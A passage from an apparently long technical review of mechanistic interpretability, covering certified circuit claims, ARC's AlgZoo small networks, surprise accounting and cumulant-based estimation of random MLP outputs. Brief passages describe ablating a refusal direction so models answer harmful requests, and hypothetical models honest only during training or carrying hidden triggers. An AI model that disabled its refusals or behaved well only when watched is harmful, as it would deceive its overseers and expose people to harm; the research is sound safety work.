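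Size is another obstacle. A graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. People then group similar features by hand to fit the diagram on a page, which loses more information.

A small circuit may also explain the most likely outputs much better than the rest. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the part of a model, of a given size, that best reproduces the model's full output. In a variety of language models, a small part made up mostly of early-layer components could reconstruct the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Someone who checks a circuit only against the model's most likely output could therefore think it complete when it explains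 little about less likely ones. Those matter for safety if tokens are sampled at random from the distribution, because an unlikely token will occasionally be sampled.

### What a finite experiment can certify

These measurements leave open how much evidence it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied claims that an experimenter can test by intervening on a network. For such claims, observing outputs can be completely uninformative. They built a recurrent network and a simple chain, each with four units, whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay, so no number of input–output tests at that delay can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

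Their main theorem gives the price of a claim. A certificate is a rule for asserting the claim that is wrong with probability at most α. If a certificate is sure to assert the claim eventually, the average number of trials it needs is at least

log(1/α) / D\*,

where D\* is the average information per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If D\* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. As α shrinks, the best experiments approach this limit.

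Suppose the claim is that a set of attention heads passes some test more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, each trial provides about 0.0167 nats of information, so a certificate with a 5% error limit needs at least about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, it needs at least 5,200. The required number of trials grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and the threshold.

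He and colleagues applied this to sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They ran a model on two prompts with different answers, copied the outputs of some attention heads at the last position from one run to the other, and checked whether the answer changed to match. A set of heads counted as sufficient if this worked more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture but different random starting weights each needed two, although all six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate.

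They then tested seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion weights, on this and two other tasks. Before testing each claim, they recorded it and predicted a range for the number of interventions it would need. Of 223 claims that some small set of heads suffices, they certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of these.

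Showing that no smaller set of heads would suffice takes more computation than showing that one set does, because every smaller set must be ruled out. Ruling out all pairs of heads took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. In one family of models that recalled countries' capitals almost perfectly, the model with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three.

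The common shortcut of measuring each set on a fixed batch of prompts did worse. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

A certified circuit in this sense still leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. The copied heads carry an answer that earlier parts of the network have already computed, and the experiment does not show how those parts compute it. The result also applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

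An intervention can even have a large effect for reasons unrelated to the claim being tested. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions and a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their choice, and Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the expert's choice still influenced the explanation internally.

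In one model, a direction in the activations recovered the expert's suggested answer with an R² of 0.95, and changing the activations along it clearly affected the explanation's next-token probabilities. A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of this effect, so most of it did not depend on which answer the expert had suggested. A comparable random direction had less effect, which would normally count as support for the expert's influence, but that comparison does not rule out the effect found with scrambled labels. The expert could still have influenced the models by another route.

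The field also lacks a precise definition of a valid interpretation, a more basic difficulty that Sun and Toneva (2026) raise in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. A single circuit may fit several algorithms, and different circuits may implement the same one. Sun and Toneva propose testing whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They alter parts of each network that play no role in the task, then check whether its activations resemble those of its altered copies more than those of the other network. If not, the two networks probably work in the same way.

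The test separated networks that sort a list from networks that count its entries, when both were built to recognise whether the list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. The average similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.43 among the different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the "Mary and John" task, the average was 0.73 within one family of language models, 0.92 within another, and 0.13 between the two. An explanation of a small model might therefore carry over to a large one in the same family, but researchers would still have to explain the small model first.

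### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

By late 2025, researchers were debating whether complete explanations should remain the goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for pragmatic interpretability, which values methods that help with concrete problems. Engels and colleagues describe ambitious interpretability as aiming to understand networks from the bottom up, by breaking them down into programs and the variables those programs use.

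Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, had already written in a review posted under the original article that its main contribution was negative, and that it led his team to abandon interpretability within months. He thought nobody had ever explained a non-toy model very faithfully, and he did not expect anyone to. He recommended that researchers test their methods on practical tasks such as detecting measurement tampering. Developers treat language models similarly, training them to predict web text but judging them by whether they are useful.

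The strongest argument for this position is that an incomplete explanation can be enough to control a model. He and colleagues removed a single direction from the activations of each of five models, which cut their refusal rates on harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding the direction made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests. Neither experiment required knowing how a model recognises a harmful request.

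Proponents of ambitious interpretability can answer that practical tasks test only for problems that researchers already know how to produce or recognise. Christiano's hypothetical model that is honest only in training could do well on every such task, but a complete explanation would reveal that its honesty depends on being in training, even if nobody had thought to check. An explanation that covers a quarter of prompts, or leaves much of the activations in error nodes, could miss this.

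One ambitious approach is to train transformers in which most weights are zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so researchers have a better chance of tracing a whole circuit. This approach does not help explain existing networks, and neither does training away the noise that obstructs compact proofs.

Some evidence suggests that complete explanations are possible for very small networks. Another comment on the causal scrubbing post reports that existing accounts of networks trained on modular arithmetic held up quite well under the test. For large models, the ambitious argument is a reason to want a complete explanation, but it isn't evidence that people could understand one. Redwood Research acknowledged in 2022 that much of what powerful AI systems do might have no understandable interpretation. It was interested in causal scrubbing partly because a program could search for explanations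 and use them without anyone reading them. ARC also plans to find and use explanations this way.

### Empirical and heuristic explanations compared

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes the goal of mechanistic interpretability as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify what happens inside a model. ARC does not require its explanations to be intelligible.

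| | Empirical interpretability | Heuristic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Object explained | A model's behaviour on a prompt or a task | A network's average output over a specified distribution of inputs |
| What counts as an explanation | Features or circuits that perform a recognisable algorithm | An argument from the weights that yields an estimate |
| Test | Change activations and compare the effect with the prediction | Compare the estimate's error with that of random sampling, or add up the remaining surprise |
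| Must a person be able to read it? | Usually | No |
| Size of model reached | Parts of commercial language models; certified claims about circuits in models with up to 7.6 billion weights | An accurate but probably incomplete account of a trained transformer with about 8,500 weights |

The achievements in the last row are very different. Researchers can show that two attention heads are enough to switch a large model's answer while knowing almost nothing about the rest of the model. A heuristic explanation must account for anything in the network that noticeably changes the average, which is hard even in trained networks with a few hundred weights.

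## 2026: Small trained models that nobody has fully explained

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small trained networks, most of which it could not explain. They are recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, grouped into four families by the simple task they perform. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 weights, but it failed to reach that level of understanding for the next largest network on which it has spent substantial effort, which has 432.

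ARC meant the collection to contribute to the debate between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. It argued that the ambitious side had worked too much on partly understanding extremely complicated models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. If people are ever to explain a model with billions of weights, explaining one with a few hundred should probably become easy first.

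In these examples, an explanation is a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. Such an estimate can be worthless, because one could guess 10% for any network that chooses between ten answers, without looking at its weights. ARC therefore compares an estimate's error with that of random sampling, as in the matching sampling principle, and uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands the network.

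### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent by far the most time on the family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Given 3, 1, 7, 5, the right answer is the fourth position. A network with d hidden neurons reads the n numbers x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ one at a time and updates a list h of d activations:

h₀ = 0,

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Wʰʰhₜ + Wʰⁱxₜ),

logits = Wᵒʰhₙ.

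The matrix Wʰⁱ feeds in the new number, Wʰʰ carries over the previous activations, and Wᵒʰ converts the final activations into one score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. The network has no biases, so it has d + d² + nd parameters. ARC measures accuracy on numbers drawn independently from a standard Gaussian.

The smallest network that ARC works through has two neurons and 10 weights. It takes two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC also built a version by hand that is always right. Its Wʰⁱ is (1, −1), its Wʰʰ has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and its Wᵒʰ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

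For the input (2, 5), the first step gives ReLU(2, −2) = (2, 0). In the second step, Wʰʰ turns this into (−2, 2) and the new number adds (5, −5), which gives ReLU(3, −3) = (3, 0). The scores are (3, −3), so the network correctly picks the first position. For (5, 2), the activations are (5, 0) and then ReLU(−3, 3) = (0, 3). The scores are (−3, 3), so the network picks the second position. For any inputs, the final activations are ReLU(x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁).

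### The trained version, region by region

The trained 10-weight network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are less tidy. We can rescale its ReLU neurons, without changing the outputs, so that Wʰⁱ is exactly (1, −1). Wʰʰ then has rows (−a, b) and (c, −d), where a and d are between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1. The output weights have the same signs as in the handmade version.

Suppose x₀ is positive. After the second step, the activations are ReLU(x₁ − a·x₀) and ReLU(c·x₀ − x₁). Only the first neuron is active if x₁ is above c·x₀, only the second if x₁ is below a·x₀, and both are active in between. A negative x₀ gives three more regions of the same kind. Within each of the six regions, the second position's score minus the first's is

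Δ = p·x₀ − q·x₁,

where p and q are positive numbers that differ from region to region. The network is right when Δ has the same sign as x₀ − x₁.

In the four regions with one active neuron, knowing which of p and q is larger is enough to show that Δ has the correct sign. For example, where x₀ is positive and only the first neuron is active, q is larger than p and x₁ is larger than x₀, so Δ is negative. The two regions with both neurons active need a stricter condition, because the line x₀ = x₁ runs through them and the network's answer switches exactly on that line only if p = q. Training has made p and q equal to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

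The remaining difference gives the error rate. It tilts the line where the answer switches by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions. A pair of independent Gaussian numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the fraction of inputs that fall between the two lines is

2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. The estimate takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. Using the exact values of p and q would make the estimate more precise still.

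### Forty bits

ARC then added up the surprise in this explanation. Each check whose result could have been different adds to the total, but rescaling the neurons adds nothing because it works for any weights.

| Fact about the weights | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights in Wʰʰ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of p and q is larger in the 4 regions with one active neuron | 4 |
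| p and q agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the 2 regions with both active | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Given these facts, the accuracy adds almost no further surprise, because the calculation is nearly exact. The second row is arguably unnecessary, because p/q equals a in the region described above, and the first row already includes the fact that a is less than 1. The same is true of the other three regions, so 36 bits might be enough.

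Whether this amounts to a full understanding depends on how many bits of optimization went into selecting the weights, which nobody has measured. ARC argues that training probably had to push p and q together to get such a low error rate, so the 22 bits describe something training did. ARC is "relatively comfortable" calling this network fully understood.

The method amounts to checking every region, which does not work for deeper networks. The network above has two regions after the first number and six after the second. If each further number tripled the count, a list of ten would give 39,366 regions. At one bit per region, the explanation would contain 39,366 bits of surprise, more than the 13,824 bits it takes to store 432 weights at 32 bits each, and the optimization behind a network cannot exceed the size of its weights. A network with 16 neurons could have far more than 39,366 regions.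 Checking them all would also take much longer than sampling.

The 32-weight network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC considered it already too deep for a check of every region to be adequate. ARC therefore used approximate symmetries, which are changes to the network or its inputs that leave the calculation almost the same, so that one check can cover several regions. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, which use different symmetries and so take different amounts of computation, and found that it could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that its explanation passes the surprise test.

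The analysis also led to a handmade network that is 99.99% accurate, which is a sign of real insight into the task. But an explanation of the trained network also has to account for its failures on 1.5% of inputs.

### Running maximums in the 432-weight network

The 432-weight network, which Zihao Chen originally trained and analysed, has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Here ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job, as in ordinary empirical interpretability. It found that neurons 2 and 4 (counting from 0) take almost no input from the other neurons. After rescaling, they approximately follow

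new neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4,

new neuron 4 = ReLU(xₜ − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number has raised it. Their sum is the largest number so far, or zero if all the numbers have been negative. This follows from the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the same difference, but with the number just before the latest left out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. For the inputs 3, 1, 7, 5, the idealised neurons take these values:

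| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is 2 because the maximum is 7 and the latest number is 5. Neuron 6 leaves out the 7, so its maximum is 5 and its value drops to 0. Neuron 1 leaves out the 1, which makes no difference. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest. The "leave-one-out maximum" then equals the second-largest number, as long as that number is not negative.

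ARC extended the idea by building a handmade network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate. It uses 22 neurons, six more than the trained network, so the trained network cannot be a copy of it. ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade version. The five neurons above were also easier to explain because most of their incoming weights are close to zero, while most of the other 11 have many substantial connections.

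The third obstacle is approximation. Every statement about the five neurons leaves out small weights and small deviations from whole numbers, and ARC has not calculated how these affect the final answer. These omissions matter more for the more complicated neurons, whose inputs come from neurons that are described only approximately. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem with structureless noise in their proofs.

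ARC considers the explanation incomplete because none of this has produced an adequate estimate of the accuracy. It expects that a good estimate would have to combine features like these with the region checks and symmetries of the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to construct most of it.

### Two readers try

Readers of the forum copy of *AlgZoo* soon tried to explain the 432-weight network themselves. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, and found that the input each receives from the previous activations is approximately

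aₙ(δ) · Mₜ + bₙ(δ) · max(Sₜ, 0),

where Mₜ is the largest number so far, Sₜ is the second-largest, and δ is how long ago the largest appeared. The coefficients depend on the neuron and on δ. This formula fitted with an R² of 0.992, or about 0.95 on some subsets of the data.

The formula agrees with ARC's account of neuron 6, whose maximum leaves out one number. If that number is the largest so far, the neuron should receive the second-largest, and otherwise the largest. But the reader had fitted the coefficients to observed activations and could only partly derive them from the weights. The reader had not examined most of the other neurons and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

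An R² of 0.992 is also further from a solution than it sounds. The unexplained 0.8% of the variance means a typical error of about 9% of a standard deviation. The network's answer depends on which of ten scores is highest, so an error of that size could change the answer when two scores are close.

The second reader, Martin Keane, found that removing almost any part of the network badly damaged its accuracy, so the network seems to use all of its neurons. When he set every number except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. In this simplified setting, he found that the activations move along a spiral from step to step, and that the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A second component, about a quarter as large, depends on whether the largest or the second-largest number came first, and shifts the answer away from the position of the largest.

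ARC asked in reply whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. ARC thought he seemed to be getting close. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. A ReLU network is linear once this is known, so he could combine all the steps after the second of the two numbers into one matrix for each pair of positions. Three directions accounted for 94–98% of the variation in the scores when the largest number came first, and a single direction accounted for 87–93% when it came second.

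He was unsure whether this was what ARC had asked for, and it did not include an estimate of the network's accuracy. His simplification also leaves out the errors that such an estimate has to predict. The network makes no mistakes when only two numbers are present, so its 4.7% error rate must come from the influence of the other eight numbers.

Nobody appears to have published a solution since. In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still presented these networks as uninterpreted. He called matching sampling without using samples a "practical intermediate target" on the way to complete understanding, and said even this was surprisingly difficult.

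### The challenge and how to score it

ARC has set the challenge of designing a method that estimates the 432-weight network's accuracy mechanistically and matches the mean squared error of random sampling using the same amount of computation. ARC would consider success on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, a major research breakthrough. A full understanding, as judged by surprise accounting, would be even harder to achieve.

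The scoring must not reward lucky or dishonest answers, since anyone can now write down 95.3%. ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, running the method on many such noisy copies, and averaging the squared errors. Averaging over networks trained from different random seeds is a better test but takes more compute. The collection includes five more networks of the same design, and a good method should work on those too.

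Sampling is hard to beat here because the network takes so little compute to run. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so ten thousand runs take about 29 million. A laptop can do that in well under a second, and the runs give the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method with the same compute budget has to do as well on average.

Gabriel Wu's estimator for the number-finding transformer would probably fail a test like this. Its estimates for damaged copies were off by about 2.5 percentage points, and sampling for the same three seconds would almost certainly have been more accurate. The transformer has twenty times as many weights as the 432-weight network, but it was easier to describe because its mechanism is simple. So the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain.

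### Is the standard too strict?

Other researchers set easier tests. In Bau Lab's monthly *Mech Interp Puzzles*, people try to work out the algorithm that a small network has learned for a toy task, such as finding the largest number in a list. By that standard, the account of running maximums and spirals might already count as substantial progress on the 432-weight network.

Sometimes it isn't clear what would count as a solution. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* discusses a contest in which Stephen Casper asked people to recover a secret labelling rule from a trained transformer. The winners did not find the rule, but they made a strong case that nobody could feasibly find it in that network, so Casper marked the challenge as solved with an asterisk.

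A numerical test at least avoids disputes of this kind, and it also protects against explanations that merely look right. The overview of IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability*, the workshop at which Hilton spoke, warns that even an untrained network can produce visually compelling explanations. Knowing an algorithm that solves the task isn't enough to explain a network either. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks trained on the same data could learn qualitatively different algorithms for modular addition after small changes to the training set-up. ARC's 99% handmade network could likewise solve the task well but be a poor description of the trained one.

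The more questionable part of ARC's standard is the limit on computation. Suppose someone used a billion multiplications to derive the model's accuracy from its weights to within one percentage point. Sampling gives an equally precise estimate after about 450 runs, or 1.3 million multiplications, so the derivation would fail ARC's test. Most people would still call it an explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano himself uses a looser requirement when he describes phenomena in mathematics and physics as understood once a mechanistic analysis approximately agrees with experiment.

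An explanation has to be limited in how much computation it uses, because otherwise a calculation that went through every region one by one would count as an explanation of any network. But there is no particular reason to set the limit at the amount of computation that sampling uses. ARC uses that threshold because it is easy to measure and suits its intended applications, such as estimating the probability of rare outputs. It is probably too strict as a definition of "explained". The 432-weight network would remain unexplained even under a looser limit, since nobody has published even a slow derivation that gets close to 95.3%.

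ARC also claims that explaining these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully explaining language models, which can easily do the same tasks. This is plausible, but a language model may do them by a different mechanism. The 432-weight network might also be unusually hard to explain, because it has only 16 neurons for a calculation that takes 22 in ARC's own design. A network with more neurons could be easier to explain.

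Recent work on a larger model has used a much looser standard. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire reported in October 2026 that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to something dangerous when it is active together with another. The small recurrent network gives his objection some support, since ARC's short formula for what neuron 7 computes does not determine how the other neurons use the result or how often the network will be wrong.

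## 2026: Estimating the outputs of random networks without running them

Every network starts training with random weights. For wide networks at that stage, ARC has used the weights to estimate the average output more accurately than random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Nobody has done this for the trained 432-weight network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, gave the algorithms, proved two theorems about them, and tested them on networks with up to 256 neurons per layer.

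The networks are MLPs with L hidden layers and no biases. They have n inputs, n outputs and n neurons in each hidden layer, where n is the width. Each weight comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps activations about the same size from layer to layer. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. An algorithm receives the weights of one network and must estimate the mean of each output over these inputs. The researchers average the squared errors over many networks. As with the one-input random network described earlier, always answering 0 would do badly.

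### Following a distribution through the layers

The algorithms are versions of cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022. They track how the activations are distributed over all inputs and never compute them for any particular input. The version that tracks means and covariances works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and covariances of 0.
2. Multiply by the weight matrix W. If the activations have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the totals entering the next layer have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
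3. Treat each neuron's total as Gaussian, and calculate the mean and variance of its ReLU output with an integral like the one for a single neuron.
4. For each pair of neurons, estimate the covariance of their outputs by multiplying the covariance of their totals by the two probabilities that each neuron is active.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, multiply by the last weight matrix, and return the means.

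For the three-neuron network with output ReLU(h₁ − h₂), this procedure gives 0.329, the first estimate calculated earlier, whereas the true mean is 0.282. The error arises in step 3 because d = h₁ − h₂ is not Gaussian. Higher cumulants measure how a distribution departs from a Gaussian.

The cumulant κ of a group of variables is the part of their average product that smaller groups do not account for. For three variables,

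E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z).

Here κ(X) is the mean of X and κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y. The same variable may appear more than once, so κ(X, X) is the variance of X. For Gaussian variables, all cumulants of order three and above are zero.

To carry cumulants through a ReLU, the algorithm also needs the function's Hermite coefficients. For an activation function φ and a Gaussian variable Y with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the coefficient of order k is

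φ̂ₖ = (1/σᵏ) · E[φ(Y) · Heₖ((Y − μ)/σ)],

where Heₖ is the Hermite polynomial of degree k. The first three are 1, z and z² − 1. Equivalently, φ̂ₖ is the kth derivative of the mean output with respect to μ. For ReLU and a standard Gaussian, the coefficients from order 0 to order 4 are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399. The coefficient of order 0 is the mean output, and for ReLU the coefficient of order 1 is the probability that the neuron is active, which step 4 uses.

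If a neuron's total Z has third and fourth cumulants κ₃ and κ₄, the leading corrections to its mean output are

E[φ(Z)] ≈ φ̂₀ + φ̂₃κ₃/6 + φ̂₄κ₄/24.

In the three-neuron network, κ₃ is 0, κ₄ is 0.559, and φ̂₄ is −0.709. The correction is therefore about −0.017, which lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313 and removes about a third of the error.

Greater width helps much more. Suppose the last neuron instead receives 256 independent first-layer outputs, half with a weight of +0.088 and half with −0.088. The variance of its total is still 0.682, but the fourth cumulant falls to 0.0044, because a sum of many small independent terms is nearly Gaussian. The simple Gaussian estimate is wrong by only about 0.00013, and sampling would need about 14 million runs to match that accuracy.

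### A neuron's covariance with itself

Step 4 uses only the first term of a longer formula. If all the totals are Gaussian, the exact covariance of two outputs is

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!) · φ̂ₖ(i) · φ̂ₖ(j) · Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ,

where the sum starts at k = 1 and φ̂ₖ(i) is the coefficient for neuron i's mean and variance.

For two standard Gaussian totals with correlation 0.1, the first term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0250 and the second is ½ × 0.399² × 0.1² ≈ 0.0008. Their sum, 0.0258, matches the exact covariance to four decimal places. The first term alone is within about 3% of the exact value.

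The same formula works badly when i and j are the same neuron. The covariance of a total with itself is its variance, here 1, so its higher powers are no smaller. The first term gives 0.25 and the first two give 0.330, but the exact variance of the neuron's output is 0.341. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, so the formula becomes more accurate as width grows. A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink with width, so the error from cutting the formula short doesn't shrink either.

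Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately. They apply the expansion to powers of the activation function, such as φ², as well as to φ. This gives what they call power cumulants, from which they recover the ordinary cumulants. When the algorithm tracks only means and covariances, this amounts to calculating each variance exactly from the means of φ and φ², as step 3 does. When the highest order tracked is odd, the algorithm also keeps one number that summarises the next order. If it tracks only means, for example, this number is the sum of the variances.

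Without these two adjustments, the method's mean squared error stayed roughly constant as networks with four hidden layers became wider, and it could no longer compete with sampling. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC discovered the adjustments only because it had reorganised its research around outperforming sampling.

A further change saves computation without affecting the estimate. At width n = 256, a full table of third cumulants has 256³ ≈ 16.8 million entries, and multiplying it by the weights takes on the order of n⁴ operations. The factorised version stores the table of highest-order cumulants as a combination of smaller tables, which makes the algorithm faster by a factor of about n from the third order upwards.

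### What the theorems guarantee

The table shows how error and computation scale with the width n for a fixed number of layers, ignoring constant factors. K is the highest order of cumulants tracked. One run of the network takes about n² operations.

| K | Mean squared error | Operations, basic | Operations, factorised | Operations for sampling to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | same | n³ |
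| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | same | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

Both theorems start from a chosen tolerance ε. Sampling achieves a mean squared error of about ε² in n²/ε² operations. The first theorem guarantees the same error from the basic algorithm in O(n²/ε²) operations, which matches sampling. The second guarantees it from the factorised algorithm in O(n/ε²) operations, a factor of n faster. These gains are smaller than those in the table because the tolerance may fall just below the error that order K can achieve, and the algorithm must then use order K + 1.

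Both theorems treat the number of layers as fixed while the width grows, and require that ε shrink no faster than some power of 1/n. The second also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². Both assume polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend the proofs. The guarantee holds only on average over random networks.

The method's main weakness is on deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error, relative to the variance of the network's output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Going from two hidden layers to eight would then multiply this bound by 4ᴷ, or 256 when K is 4, whereas sampling's error does not grow with depth. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the error tolerance is very small.

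### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. To find the true means, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. They compared methods by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications.

At width 256, the factorised algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, tracking fourth cumulants did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws do, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

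The error fell with width as predicted, in proportion to 1/nᴷ, but only once the networks were wide enough. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse. That is a problem for the trained networks in AlgZoo, since the 432-weight network has only 16 neurons.

The gains are also measured in FLOPs rather than time. The algorithms often ran slower than sampling because Wu and colleagues had not optimised some operations that add little to the FLOP count but take up most of the running time.

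The rare-event test is the most relevant to ARC's safety goals. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that equals 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the estimated mean became the probability of exceeding 3. They used networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers before the threshold. Tracking third cumulants took about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. With that many runs, sampling does worse than guessing a probability of zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700.

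The algorithm's relative error was below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, around 1 in 570,000. It beat sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller. These results exceed what the matching sampling principle requires, since an answer of zero would satisfy it at this budget. However, these rare events come from the smooth tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution. A model with a hidden trigger would be a harder test, because its ordinary behaviour might not show how often the trigger occurs.

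### Training on an estimate

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can minimise them. ARC calls this mechanistic training. It could make a dangerous event less likely even if the event never happened during training. ARC hopes that models trained this way would generalise differently and be less likely to behave well only during training.

So far ARC has tried this only on a toy problem. Wu and colleagues took a random "teacher" network of width 16 and trained a "student" of width 8 to imitate it, which is called distillation. Distillation usually relies on sampled inputs, but they instead minimised a mechanistic estimate of the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary distillation with a similar amount of computation per step. They suggest the estimates may have become less accurate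 as the student's weights stopped being random.

Others had used similar methods. Wu and colleagues credit Frey and Hinton (1999) with formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU neuron, and Wright and colleagues (2024) with the covariance formula above. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues trained small models to classify images, including handwritten digits, by propagating means and covariances for each class. Wu and colleagues added the higher orders, the error analysis for random networks, and the adjustments it led to.

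### Why trained weights break the method

In a wide random network, each relationship among several neurons is weak, so the algorithm can leave out the high-order terms. Training can make one of these relationships strong. Suppose three activations each equal +1 or −1, each pair is uncorrelated, and the third is always the product of the first two. An estimate from means and covariances puts the average product of all three at 0, but the true value is 1.

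Tracking third cumulants would correct this example. But if one activation were the product of nine others, only a tenth-order cumulant would reveal it, and a layer of 256 neurons contains about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten. An algorithm can't check them all, so it needs information about which groups matter. ARC suspects that advice could supply this information, and that each step of gradient descent could update the advice. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and a rule for updating the advice as the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

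One proposal for this step applies "structure versus randomness", a distinction Terence Tao has used in mathematics, to the weights. It divides them into a structured component, which training selected because it lowers the loss, and a component that one can treat as random. For example, suppose training has added a strong pattern to an otherwise random weight matrix, so that the next layer responds mainly to one weighted sum of the activations. An estimator could track the full distribution of that sum and use low-order cumulants for everything else.

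In a more general version, the advice describes a structured distribution of weights from which the model's actual weights look like a random draw. The advice would compress the weights by recording the pattern and leaving out the random details. ARC doubts that the idea works exactly as stated, because a model might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, and then use the result. The structure that matters would then be in the scrambled values, and a compressed description of the original weights would miss it. Wu and colleagues left further development of the proposal to future work.

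### Random products

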